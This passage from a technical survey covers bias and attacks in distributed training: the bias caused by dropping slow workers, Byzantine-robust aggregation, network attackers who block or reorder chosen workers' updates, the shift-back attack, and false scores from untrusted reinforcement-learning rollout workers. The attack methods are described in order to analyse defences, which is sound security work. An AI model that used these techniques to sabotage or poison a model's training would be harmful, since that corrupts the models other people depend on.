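Discarding half of every worker's updates makes training noisier but doesn't change the result. If only the slow workers lose half their updates, the model moves to $0.15/0.85$, or about 0.18. This lowers the fast workers' loss and raises the slow workers' loss, so an operator who tests the model only on fast machines would see an improvement.

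The fourth row could describe asynchronous training in which slow workers send half as many updates as fast workers and the server also gives those updates less weight because they are delayed. A learning rate that falls with delay therefore favours fast workers.

In general, let $p_i$ be the chance that worker $i$'s update counts in a given round, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these chances. With many workers, the average update is approximately

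$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\nabla f_i(x)}{\sum_i p_i}=\nabla f(x)+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(p_i,\nabla f_i(x)\right)}{\bar p}.$$

The last term is the bias, which is zero if a worker's chance of taking part is unrelated to its gradient. Otherwise, more training does not remove it. In the third row of the table, the bias at the best value, 0.3, is $0.105/0.85$, or about 0.12, so the model keeps moving down from 0.3 even though the true gradient there is zero.

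### Slow phones in Meta's system

Meta measured this bias on real phones. *PAPAYA* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's federated learning system, which trained a next-word prediction model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Training times varied by a factor of more than 100, and a synchronous round with 1,000 phones took 21 times the average phone's training time.

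One study compared three ways of handling slow phones by measuring the model's perplexity after a million updates with each. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts text better.

| Method | Perplexity, all phones | Perplexity, phones in the 99th percentile by amount of data | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, waiting for every selected phone | 68.4 | 47.8 | 131 |
| Synchronous, with 30% over-selection | 73.0 | 73.2 | 19 |
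| Asynchronous, with FedBuff | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18 |

Over-selection made training seven times as fast, but the slowest phones were often the ones with the most data. Perplexity rose by about 7% overall but by 53% for the phones with the most data, so the overall figure understates the harm to those phones. Huba and colleagues also give these increases as 6% and 50%.

The asynchronous result combines two effects, because the asynchronous server also changed the model more often. To separate them, Huba and colleagues made the asynchronous server wait for 1,000 updates before each change to the model, as the synchronous server did. After ten hours, its training loss was 3.4% lower than with over-selection. Waiting for only 100 updates lowered the loss by another 3.5%.

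Even the slow synchronous method did not include everyone. A phone could take part only while idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and the system stopped any phone that needed more than four minutes. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about people whose phones rarely meet those conditions.

Asynchronous training avoided the bias because Meta's server replaces each phone that finishes with another, so a fast phone doesn't get extra turns. In a fixed group of hospitals that each start again as soon as they finish, a hospital that works half as fast sends half as many updates, and the bias returns. Koloskova and colleagues propose assigning work at random, which solves this problem for fixed groups.

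### When slow workers have data that nobody else has

In Meta's experiment, slow phones mostly had more data. The loss can be worse if slow workers have a different kind of data. *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (Hard, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) showed this in simulations at Google. The researchers divided a dataset of handwritten characters among 3,400 workers and left images of the digits 0 to 4 on only 800 of them.

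In one scenario, a worker's speed depended only on how many images it had. In the other, the 800 workers with those digits had a median time of 152 seconds, compared with 59 seconds for the rest. With over-selection, the server invited 60 workers and used the first 50 replies. On average, about 14 of the 60 come from the slow group, so discarding the last ten replies can remove most of the slow workers invited.

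The results below are for FedAdam, a synchronous method that adapts its step sizes during training. They are medians over ten runs.

| Scenario | Policy | Accuracy on digits 0 to 4 | Overall accuracy | Simulated time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed unrelated to the kind of data | Wait for all | 79.1% | 85.3% | 132 |
| Speed unrelated to the kind of data | Over-selection | 81.3% | 85.4% | 61 |
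| Workers with digits 0 to 4 are slow | Wait for all | 79.8% | 85.4% | 214 |
| Workers with digits 0 to 4 are slow | Over-selection | 55.8% | 80.2% | 74 |

Over-selection did no harm in the first scenario. In the second, it lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points on the digits that slow workers held, but by only five points overall.

In the second scenario, FedBuff reached 82% accuracy on the slow workers' digits, with a 90% interval from 65% to 88%. With an interval this wide, a single run would be weak evidence of whether FedBuff performs well on those digits.

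Another policy is to have slow workers stop early and send what they have finished, so they still take part but each contributes less training. This also did badly. With FedAvg, the standard synchronous method, a time limit lowered accuracy on the five digits from 71% to 58%. In a similar test on photographs, where slow workers had all the images of vehicles, it lowered accuracy on vehicles from 48% to 18%.

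The harm was much smaller in a test on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, where the slow workers were people who wrote about mathematics or C++. They wrote enough like other users that a model trained mostly on the others' posts could still predict their text. The harm therefore depends on how similar the remaining data is to the missing data. Hard and colleagues point out that slow phones tend to be older and cheaper, so discarding their updates might cause a speech model to make more mistakes with some dialects.

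### Robust rules can remove honest minorities

A robust rule can remove a minority even when every worker is honest and replies on time. In the example with minima at 0 and 1, 70% of workers send $x$ and 30% send $x-1$. The median is $x$, so the model settles at 0, exactly as if the server had discarded every slow worker. Other rules remove less of the minority's influence, depending on how many faults the engineer allows for. With ten workers:

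| Rule | Model settles at |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.30 |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean, two values dropped at each end | 0.17 |
| Trimmed mean, three values dropped at each end | 0 |
| Krum, set for three faults | 0 |
| Centred clipping, radius 0.7 or more | 0.30 |
| Centred clipping, radius 0.35 | 0.15 |

Bucketing, which averages workers' gradients in random groups before applying the rule, can restore the minority's influence. With many workers in groups of ten, the median group contains three members of the minority, and the model settles at about 0.3. But once about 7% of workers are Byzantine, half of the groups contain at least one, and the median no longer protects the model.

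A robust rule can also magnify the effect of missing updates. Suppose the slow workers, with their minimum at 1, are now 60% of the total. The mean settles at 0.6 and the median at 1. If slightly more than a third of the slow workers' updates are missing, the fast workers become the majority, so the median falls to 0, while the mean falls only to about 0.5. An attacker who can delay messages could cause that change without controlling any workers.

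### Blocking chosen workers

*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who stops honest updates from reaching the server, for example by compromising a router or jamming a wireless network. The paper suggests that a government could use the attack to keep a minority language out of a word-prediction model.

The attacker first has to find the workers that matter for a chosen class of data. It joins training as an ordinary participant, so it receives every new model, and it keeps some examples of the class. In each round it measures how much the loss on these examples fell. It can test each worker's update separately if traffic is unencrypted. When traffic is encrypted, it sees only who took part, so it gives every participant in the round the same score. After enough rounds, it averages each worker's scores and blocks the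 workers with the highest averages.

One test used DBPedia, a collection of short articles in 14 categories. Ten of the 60 workers took part in each round, and 15 of the 60 had articles from the target category. The attacker correctly identified ten of those 15 on average after 30 rounds with encrypted traffic, and all 15 after 20 rounds when the traffic was unencrypted.

Blocking five workers cut accuracy on one category from 87% to 17% with unencrypted traffic and to 22% with encrypted traffic. Overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 91% or 92%, because the category made up a fourteenth of the test data. The choice of workers mattered far more than their number. In another test on DBPedia, blocking five workers at random left accuracy on the target category at 54%, compared with 53% without an attack. Blocking five workers known to have data from that category reduced it to 6%.

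DBPedia was one of the more vulnerable datasets. On photographs of clothing, the encrypted attack lowered accuracy on one class by only one point, from 95% to 94%. On handwritten digits, blocking ten workers lowered accuracy on the digit 0 from 80% to 76% when 15 of the 100 workers had many examples of it. The attack works best when few workers hold examples of the target class and the model learns that class slowly.

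Encryption alone gives limited protection, since the attacker needs only the list of participants and the public model. Robust aggregation doesn't help, because every update that reaches the server is honest.

### Delaying and reordering updates

If the server discards gradients past a delay threshold, an attacker who can delay messages may not need to block them, because holding a message past the threshold has the same effect as blocking it. A Byzantine worker can get honest gradients discarded even without access to the network, by flooding the server until they all arrive past the threshold. A server that uses a threshold therefore also needs to limit how often each worker can send.

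An attacker can also move the model by changing only the order of updates. Suppose seven workers have their minimum at 0 and three have theirs at 1, and the server applies each gradient as it arrives. The attacker delays messages so that in each round the gradients from the seven arrive before those from the three. Assume every gradient is fresh, so that any effect comes from the order alone.

| Learning rate | Model after the seven gradients | Model after the three gradients |
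|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

These values apply once the pattern has repeated many times. Every worker contributes equally and no message is lost or altered, but the final model still depends on when training stops. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduces this effect, as does averaging a full round of gradients before each update.

### When Byzantine workers form a majority of one round

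In a large system the server samples a few workers for each round. Even if most workers are honest, chance will sometimes produce a sample that is mostly Byzantine. If a quarter of a large population is Byzantine, the odds are:

| Workers sampled | Chance of a Byzantine majority | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | Once in 10 rounds |
| 11 | 3.4% | Once in 29 rounds |
| 21 | 0.64% | Once in 160 rounds |
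| 51 | 0.006% | Once in 17,000 rounds |

Over-selection makes a Byzantine majority more likely if Byzantine workers reply first. If the server invites 27 workers and uses the first 21 replies, the chance rises from 0.64% to 5.3%.

A single round in which Byzantine workers form a majority can be enough to undo all training. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with an attack called shift-back. Byzantine workers follow the protocol until they form a majority, then all send the vector that points from the current model back to the initial one. Checking the workers' past behavior would reveal nothing suspicious before that round.

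The test of the attack used 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, and sampled four per round. At least three of the four sampled workers are Byzantine in 3.2% of rounds, so there is a 96% chance that this happens at least once in 100 rounds. On a simple classification task where all workers had the same data, a median with bucketing left the model stuck near its starting point.

Earlier work by Data and Diggavi avoided the problem by sampling at least three times as many workers as there are Byzantine ones, which means 15 of the 20 here. Malinovsky and colleagues instead limit the damage a bad round can do. In their method, the server keeps a running estimate of the gradient. As in variance reduction, each sampled worker sends the difference between its gradients at the current model $x_{k+1}$ and the previous model $x_k$. The server shortens any difference longer than

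$$\lambda_{k+1}=2L\,\|x_{k+1}-x_k\|,$$

combines the differences with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate.

If the loss has smoothness constant $L$, an honest worker's gradient difference is at most half the clipping threshold, so clipping doesn't change it. If workers compress their messages, clipping may shorten some honest differences. If the model has just moved by 0.1 and $L=1$, the threshold is 0.2. Even if all four workers are Byzantine, they can then change the estimate by at most 0.2, provided the aggregation rule's output is no longer than its longest input.

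Errors could still build up over many rounds, so the server occasionally requests complete gradients from a larger group. This group must be large enough to keep the share of Byzantine workers within what the rule tolerates. If five of the 20 workers are Byzantine and the rule tolerates 40%, the server needs complete gradients from at least 13 workers. These rounds are again vulnerable to stragglers, and setting a deadline would break the guarantee if Byzantine workers responded early enough to exceed the tolerated share of the gradients received.

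In the test above, the method converged to the best model and needed less computation than training with all 20 workers in every round. The theoretical guarantee is more limited. For four workers out of 20, that 40% limit and a one-in-five chance of a large round, the proof only covers learning rates up to about $1/(100L)$, even with the most favourable constants for the robust rule. The guarantee also leaves an error floor when workers' data differ.

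Malinovsky and colleagues suggest a simpler version for use with existing methods, in which the server clips the difference between each worker's vector and the previous round's output. They tested it on handwritten digits, with data that differed between workers, using two robust rules with worker momentum. Without clipping, neither rule withstood the shift-back attack. Clipping did not worsen results under the other attacks. They have not proved that this version converges.

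### Reusing each worker's last update

Waiting for slow workers removes the bias but costs time. A server can instead keep each worker's latest gradient and continue using it until a new one arrives. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) proposes this in a method called ACE (All-Client Engagement). The analysis behind it splits the error of an asynchronous update into three parts: sampling noise, delay, and the bias that comes from using only some of the workers. ACE removes the third part by averaging the latest gradients $U_i$ from all $n$ workers on every arrival:

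$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i.$$

In the example with minima at 0 and 1, a worker that sends updates ten times as often still counts only once, so the model settles at 0.3. The guarantee holds however much the workers' data differ, provided every worker reports within some maximum delay.

In sorting newsgroup posts by topic, ACE reached 63.7% accuracy when workers held posts on very different topics, compared with 49.3% for ordinary asynchronous SGD. When workers held posts on similar topics, ACE reached 73.1% and asynchronous SGD 62.2%. ACE's lead was still 11 points when there was little bias to remove, so much of its gain probably came from averaging more gradients.

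Like Dahan and Levy's method, ACE stores a vector from every worker, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32 would cut this to a quarter. ACE can also keep only a running average on the server and have each worker send the change since its last gradient. Neither version suits training across millions of phones, most of which rarely take part.

None of these tests included an attacker, and reusing old gradients creates several opportunities for one. ACE takes a plain mean, so one Byzantine vector can move the model anywhere, and reuse keeps that vector in the mean after the worker falls silent. Blocking an honest worker also becomes more harmful. Suppose ten workers share the loss $x^2/2$ and the model starts at 8. If an attacker blocks one worker after its first gradient, that gradient of 8 stays in the average, and the model settles where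 $0.9x+0.8=0$, at about -0.89. If the blocked worker were discarded instead, the model would settle at 0.

The version with a running average is riskier still, because the server has no copy of a worker's previous gradient and so cannot check the change that the worker reports. A Byzantine worker can send the same false change repeatedly, and each copy stays in the average.

A variant called ACED leaves out gradients older than a threshold, which limits the harm from blocked workers. In tests where up to 70% of workers dropped out halfway through training, thresholds between 10 and 50 updates worked well. But a threshold reintroduces some bias. The paper's bound on this bias shrinks to zero only if exclusions become rare, and stays constant if the same worker is always too slow. Flooding is also a danger, because a worker that sends more than 50 updates while the others compute one can make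 its own gradient the only one in the average.

If the server took the median of the stored gradients instead of the mean, it would limit the damage from false vectors, but it would also remove the honest minority that ACE was meant to include.

### Giving more weight to workers that rarely report

Survey statisticians correct for groups that rarely reply by giving each of their replies more weight. A server can do the same by dividing each update by $p_i$, the worker's chance of taking part. In the example where half of the slow workers' updates are missing, the other half count double and the model settles at 0.3 again. The server does not have to store any gradients.

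The correction fails for a worker that never reports, because no weight can replace data the server has never received. It is also noisy, because a worker that reports in 1% of rounds has a weight of 100, and a single unrepresentative batch from it can change the model substantially. The server also has to estimate $p_i$, and the estimate may be poor for the workers that need the correction.

A Byzantine worker can gain a large weight by staying silent. If it reports in 1% of rounds, it has a weight of 100 when it does report. Its average influence is the same as any other worker's, but it can use all of that influence at once, perhaps just before training ends. A weighted median gives no protection if the other nine workers in that round have a weight of 1 each, because the Byzantine worker has 100 of the total weight of 109. Capping weights at 5 would prevent this, but an honest worker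 that reports in 1% of rounds would then have only 5% of its full influence.

Severi and colleagues change how often the server selects workers instead of how much weight it gives their updates. The server uses the attacker's scoring method to find workers whose updates help a chosen class, then doubles their chance of selection. In the DBPedia test, this raised accuracy on that class from 17% to 96%, above the 87% without an attack. The server must know which class to protect and have examples of it.

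If no attack is under way, selecting a minority of workers twice as often can push the model too far toward them. With ten workers, doubling how often the three slow ones are selected gives them 60% of all places, and the model in the example settles at 0.6.

A Byzantine worker could also send helpful updates until the server selects it more often. When the attacker added five poisoning workers to the DBPedia attack, accuracy on the category was 3% with the new selection method alone, 0% with only a limit on the length of updates, and 94% with both.

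### Learning from updates that arrive too late

A server can also use late updates without waiting for them or applying them directly. Hard and colleagues do this through distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs of another. Their method, FARe-DUST, updates the model from the fastest replies as usual and also stores the combined change from each recent round. When a late update arrives, the server adds it to the stored change for its round.

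In each round, the server gives every worker the current model and a teacher model, which it makes by applying one randomly chosen stored change to the current model. The worker trains on its own data while keeping its outputs close to the teacher's, so fast workers can learn about data they do not have.

When slow workers held the digits 0 to 4, FARe-DUST reached 91.7% accuracy on those digits and 87.0% overall, and took the same time as over-selection. A second method, FeAST-on-MSG, uses late updates to build a separate model. It reached 99.2% on those digits but only 65.2% overall, because its settings gave slow workers too much influence. Both comparisons favour the new methods, since Hard and colleagues tuned them for accuracy on the slow workers' data but used mostly standard settings for FedAdam. On photographs, FARe-DUST was about as accurate as FedAdam and more than twice as fast.

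Hard and colleagues did not test the methods against attackers. A Byzantine worker could deliberately reply late to avoid any checks the server makes on the fastest replies. In FARe-DUST, its update would then enter one of up to 50 stored changes and reach about one worker in 50 each round until the server deletes it. Those workers still train mainly on their own data, so the update does less harm than if the server added it directly to the model. In FeAST-on-MSG, the late update goes directly into the final model. With either method, the server should limit the norm of late updates and apply the same robust rule to them as to punctual ones, but this could again exclude the unusual workers that these methods are meant to include.

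## What large language model training does about slow, failing and untrusted machines

Most of the experiments described so far used small models. Training a large language model takes thousands of processors and many weeks, and the choice of defences depends mainly on who owns the machines.

### Silent errors in a company's own cluster

Most hardware faults in a large cluster are obvious. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs. Silent data corruption accounted for six of these, or about 1.4%. The true number of corruption cases may be higher, because undetected errors don't interrupt training.

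*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The researchers paired each with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both, so any difference had to come from the fault. Within a single step, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the true gradient's length. In pretraining, the loss curves from the faulty and healthy machines matched, but the models' parameters drifted apart.

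Fine-tuning was riskier. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, the loss jumped on three of the faulty machines. The loss recovered on two of them, but on the third the jump came near the end of training, and the final model scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%.

Operators have several defences:

| Defence | How it works | What it can miss |
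|---|---|---|
| Replay | A second machine repeats a step, and any difference reveals a fault | Faults in steps that nobody repeats |
| Checksums | Extra sums test whether the result of a matrix multiplication is consistent | Errors no larger than ordinary rounding |
| Gradient-norm check | The system flags gradients of unusual length | Wrong gradients of normal length |
| Gradient clipping | The system shortens any gradient above a maximum length | Wrong directions |
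| Removing suspect machines | The operator tests machines and replaces those that fail | Faults that appear between tests |

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* found checksums unreliable on its faulty machines and recommends replay. One proposal adds a spare replica (a group of processors with its own copy of the model) that repeats the work of a different replica at each step. With 1,000 replicas, the spare adds 0.1% to the hardware. But if the spare chooses the replica at random and a fault affects 1% of a replica's steps, catching the fault takes 100,000 steps on average.

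Other methods repeat only the most suspicious or vulnerable work. Altenbernd and colleagues recompute the latest step when they detect signs of a harmful update, which worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* always recomputes one part of the attention mechanism, where errors in the forward pass had lasting effects. This recomputation and two other safeguards together slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76% on two models of about a billion parameters or less. Both tests used injected faults.

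None of these defences is a robust aggregation rule in the formal sense. In the first section's example, nine workers send 1 and one sends -19, so the mean is -1. Clipping the mean to a maximum length of 1 leaves it unchanged, and the step still goes the wrong way. The strict definition requires a rule to return 1, because all the honest inputs are equal. Replay comes closest, because a majority vote over three copies of every calculation could correct one fault, as in DRACO.

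These weaker defences are often enough because accidental faults are rare and uncoordinated. If one of 1,000 replicas has an error equal to 5.1% of its gradient's length, the mean moves by about 0.005% of that length. A flipped exponent bit can cause a far larger error, though clipping then limits the damage to one step of normal length. Training can usually recover from one bad step, but an attacker who controlled a replica could repeat the damage at every step.

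### DiLoCo: sending the result of many steps

Exchanging gradients at every step requires very fast connections. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) reduces this traffic by having each worker train alone for $H$ steps. If all $M$ workers start from the model $\theta$ and worker $m$ ends at $\theta_m$, the system averages their movements:

$$\Delta=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta-\theta_m).$$

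It then treats $\Delta$, called a pseudo-gradient or outer gradient, as if it were a gradient, and usually applies it with momentum. For example, on the loss $x^2/2$, a worker that starts at 8 with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches 5.83 after three steps and sends the difference, 2.17, in one message instead of sending a gradient at each step.

Ordinary DiLoCo waits for every worker. Asynchronous versions don't, but their updates can be very stale, since a delay of one outer update can represent $H$ local steps by every other worker. *HeLoCo* (2026) finds that some parts of a late pseudo-gradient can point against the current direction of training while others remain useful, so it corrects the parts separately. *LACCO* (2026) avoids stale updates altogether. It keeps the workers synchronised but lets them compute while messages are in transit.

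*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) combines several of the waiting policies described earlier. It divides a cluster into learners, each a group of chips with its own copy of the model. A central server, the syncer, collects one fragment of the model at a time, so learners never have to send the whole model at once. The syncer needs a quorum of only one learner, but it uses any spare time before the next deadline as a grace window for others to join.

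The grace window matters a great deal. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners of different speeds:

| Policy | Share of time spent on useful work | Average score, text tasks | Average score, image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Quorum of one with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

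Without the window, the syncer often used only one learner's update at a time. With it, the system kept all the machines busy and lost almost no accuracy.

The researchers also simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a chip in the cluster fails about every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that drops failed machines and continues. A 5-billion-parameter model scored about the same with either method.

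This design deals with failure but not malice. The syncer weights each learner by

$$\text{tokens}\times\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}},$$

where the learner itself reports how many tokens (pieces of text) it has processed and in how many steps. A learner that doubled its token count would get four times the weight. That is acceptable when Google owns every learner, but it would be dangerous with strangers.

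Asynchrony also makes a run harder to reproduce, because the result depends on the order in which messages arrive. Google's system logs this order so that engineers can replay the run exactly.

### Training on strangers' computers

Several public projects have trained language models over the internet:

| Run | Scale | Who could join |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, by Prime Intellect | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens, up to 14 nodes with 112 GPUs | Approved participants |
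| Consilience, on Nous Research's Psyche network | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, by Templar | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens, up to 20 contributors per round | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B, by Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens, 330 contributor nodes over 40 days | Anyone with the hardware |

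The first two runs controlled who could take part, which prevents most deliberate sabotage but not errors from a trusted participant's faulty chip. The two open runs needed other protection, and their methods were very different.

### Covenant-72B: testing what each update does

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each contributor supplied at least eight high-end GPUs. Each round, contributors trained for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, and uploaded a compressed pseudo-gradient. From every 4,096 parameters they sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made the message 146 times smaller than one containing every value in 32 bits. Contributors kept the changes they didn't send and added most of that remainder to the next round's changes.

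A validator then selected updates using Gauntlet, a method from *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which tested it on an open run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The validator applies a contributor's update to the model and measures whether the loss falls on a small batch of text. Zeno++ approximates this test with an inner product. Measuring the loss directly suits DiLoCo because recomputing a pseudo-gradient to check it would mean repeating all 30 steps.

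The validator also assigns each contributor its own text. If an update lowers the loss more on random text than on the assigned text, the contributor gets a negative score, since it may have copied someone else's work. Testing everyone in every round would be slow, so the validator tests a sample of contributors each round and keeps a long-term ranking. It runs quicker checks on everyone, such as whether a contributor has the current model.

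On average, 24.4 contributors were active and the system used 16.9 of their updates. This resembles over-selection, except that the validator chooses by score rather than speed, so an attacker gains nothing by replying first. The spare contributors also replace any that drop out.

Finally, the system scales updates relative to their median length. In the example with nine 1s and a -19, this would shorten the -19 to -1, and the mean would be 0.8. This still isn't robust in the strict sense, because the correct answer is 1. But if all honest updates are the same, attackers can't reverse the step as long as they are a minority.

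The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text. This is good evidence that open participation can produce a useful model, but weaker evidence about security, because nobody knows how many contributors, if any, tried to do harm. An update containing a backdoor could also pass the loss test if it improved the model on ordinary text.

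### Pluralis-8B: checking who joins

Avraham and colleagues wanted each worker to need only one consumer GPU, which can't hold a whole 8.6-billion-parameter model, so they divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each worker one stage. Outside contributors could join only the five middle stages. Each of those had about 15 workers, a few of which belonged to Pluralis.

Workers in the same stage take their own training steps and average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. Training continues during the exchange. Only Pluralis's machines calculate the averages, because the failure of a machine doing this would leave a whole slice of the model without averaging. If a contributor sends its part too late, the round proceeds without it, and a contributor that doesn't receive the result keeps its own values. A worker that fails two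 of its last three rounds shuts itself down.

A new worker usually starts with an old copy of the model. For 400 steps it receives averages, but its own contribution to them has zero weight. For another 100 steps it processes data to warm up its optimiser, still with zero weight. Avraham and colleagues saw no significant jumps in the loss when workers finished this process, although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy suffered only when participation in the averaging fell below about 85%, and it recovered once the failing workers were gone.

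Dropping slow workers causes little of the bias described in the previous section, because no worker holds unique data. Separate machines store the text and send each piece to whichever workers are available.

The system guards against false updates mostly by controlling which machines can join. A central service checks that each new machine runs an unmodified copy of the software, then issues a signed credential that expires unless the service renews it. The system then takes a plain weighted average of the updates, using each worker's own count of its examples as the weight. Each worker also clips its own gradients. An attacker who got past the software check could therefore skip the clipping, exaggerate its count and send any parameters it liked. A machine with a faulty chip would also pass the check if it ran the correct software.

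### False signals between stages

Splitting a model into stages gives attackers another target. Workers pass activations (intermediate results) forward and gradients of those activations back. A false activation corrupts every later stage before any gradient reaches an aggregation rule.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, places trusted machines between the stages. These machines keep a running average of the signals from each stage and use four measures of distance to compare each new signal with it. They set limits on the distances from the normal spread of recent signals, and ban a worker after five violations or immediately after an extreme one. Every worker must be honest during an initial period of training so that the first averages are reliable.

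The researchers tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82. Malicious workers that sent activations of all zeros raised it to 11.76, but with SENTINEL it was 3.81. SENTINEL caught none of the workers that reversed the signs of some or all of their gradient values, but those attacks raised the loss only to between 3.89 and 3.99. On a 4-billion-parameter model with 176 workers, SENTINEL caught 69% of the malicious workers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

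### Stale samples in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers improve language models through reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, a program or another model scores them, and a learner makes high-scoring responses more likely. Generating the responses takes most of the time, so many systems do it on separate rollout workers. The learner keeps updating the model while these workers run.

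The workers now send samples instead of gradients. The learner computes each gradient on the current model, so the gradient itself isn't out of date, but the response came from an older model that might have written something different. The usual correction multiplies a sample's influence by

$$\frac{\text{probability of the response under the current model}}{\text{probability under the model that wrote it}}.$$

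This ratio can become very large. If the current model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is about 21,000, and one sample can dominate the update. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that capping the ratio limits this but introduces a bias that depends on the delay. *Stale but Stable* (2026) tightens the cap for the most stale samples.

Systems also limit staleness directly. *DORA* (2026) allows samples up to three model versions old. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) describes ECHO-2, which uses rollout workers spread over a wide area and lets the operator choose the limit. The safe amount of delay depends on the algorithm. In *GAC* (2026), a correction based on gradient alignment kept an 8-billion-parameter model at 53.7% accuracy with a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% with fresh samples. Training without the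 correction collapsed at a staleness of 32.

Discarding stale samples can bias training in much the same way as discarding updates from slow phones. Hard problems need longer answers, which take longer to write, so a system that ranks samples by total staleness may throw away too many hard problems. In DORA's logs, responses one version old were 47% longer than fresh ones and were correct 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones. The accuracy gap disappeared when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) therefore separates the delay while a worker writes a response from the delay while the finished response waits in a queue.

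### Checking samples from untrusted workers

All of these corrections assume that each sample came from the model version on its label. An untrusted worker could use a model that takes less compute to run, or report a false probability or score. One false score can affect other samples, because GRPO, a common algorithm, compares responses to the same question with each other. If all eight responses to a question are wrong and score 0, training favours none of them. If a worker falsely gives one a score of 1, the average becomes 0.125. Training then favours that response by 0.875 and penalises each of the others by 0.125.

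The learner can check the mathematical answer or run the program's tests itself instead of relying on reported scores. It can also pass a finished response through the stated model version to recalculate the probabilities. This is much faster than writing the response, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. Small differences between chips and software mean that even honest probabilities won't match exactly, so the check needs some tolerance, and an attacker can go undetected by staying within it.

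Neither check catches a worker that generates ten genuine responses and submits only those that push the model in a chosen direction. To prevent this, the learner could choose the random seed for each response and regenerate a few of them, though the same small differences can also keep an honest response from matching its regenerated copy.

### Which robust rules have been tested at this scale

Neither of the open runs used a published robust aggregation rule such as the trimmed mean or Krum. The tests with known attackers used much smaller models:

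| Source | Method | Model | Workers | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* | Robust training with normalised momentum | 0.4 million parameters | 20, three of them Byzantine | Byzantine updates |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | Krum and Bulyan, with SENTINEL | 0.6 billion | 128, in 16 stages of eight | False signals between stages |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | SENTINEL | 4 billion | 176 | False activations between stages |
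| Avraham and colleagues | Software check and plain average | 8.6 billion | About 60 contributors at a time | None known |
| Lidin and colleagues | Loss test and scaling by median length | 72 billion | 16.9 per round on average | Unknown |

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) calls its language model a larger-scale experiment, but Covenant-72B is 180,000 times as large.

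Dolatabadi and colleagues' test of Krum and Bulyan shows that a language model can train under these rules with only slightly higher loss, but not that the rules would stop an attack on the gradients. The loss was 3.87 with Krum and 3.88 with Bulyan, compared with 3.83 for SENTINEL and ordinary averaging. Three of the eight workers in each stage were malicious, but with eight inputs Krum can tolerate only two faults and Bulyan only one. The malicious workers also tampered with the signals between stages, not with the gradients that Krum and Bulyan combined.

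The test did not measure how much memory or communication the rules need, but both can be estimated. In a company's cluster, replicas usually add their gradients together as they pass them along, so no machine receives them separately. Each replica's connection carries about twice the size of the gradient. A trimmed mean could use the same amount of traffic if each replica collected one slice of every gradient, computed the trimmed mean of that slice and sent the result to the others. Each replica would need memory for about one extra gradient, or 32 gigabytes for 8 billion 32-bit parameters.

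Avraham and colleagues' system already sends slices to a few machines for averaging. Those machines could use a trimmed mean instead without changing the network traffic. Each worker in a middle stage sends about 180 megabytes per round, so with 16 workers and four averaging machines, each machine would have to hold at most about 0.7 gigabytes.

Compression is a bigger obstacle to using a robust rule in Covenant-72B. Each contributor sends about 2 gigabytes per round and downloads all the selected updates, so it already has the separate vectors that a robust rule needs. But each vector has values for only 1.6% of the parameters and zeros for the rest. With 17 contributors, the median for a parameter would be zero unless at least nine had sent a change in the same direction, so a coordinate-wise median would discard most of what the honest contributors had learned.

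## Testing a system before use and monitoring it in operation

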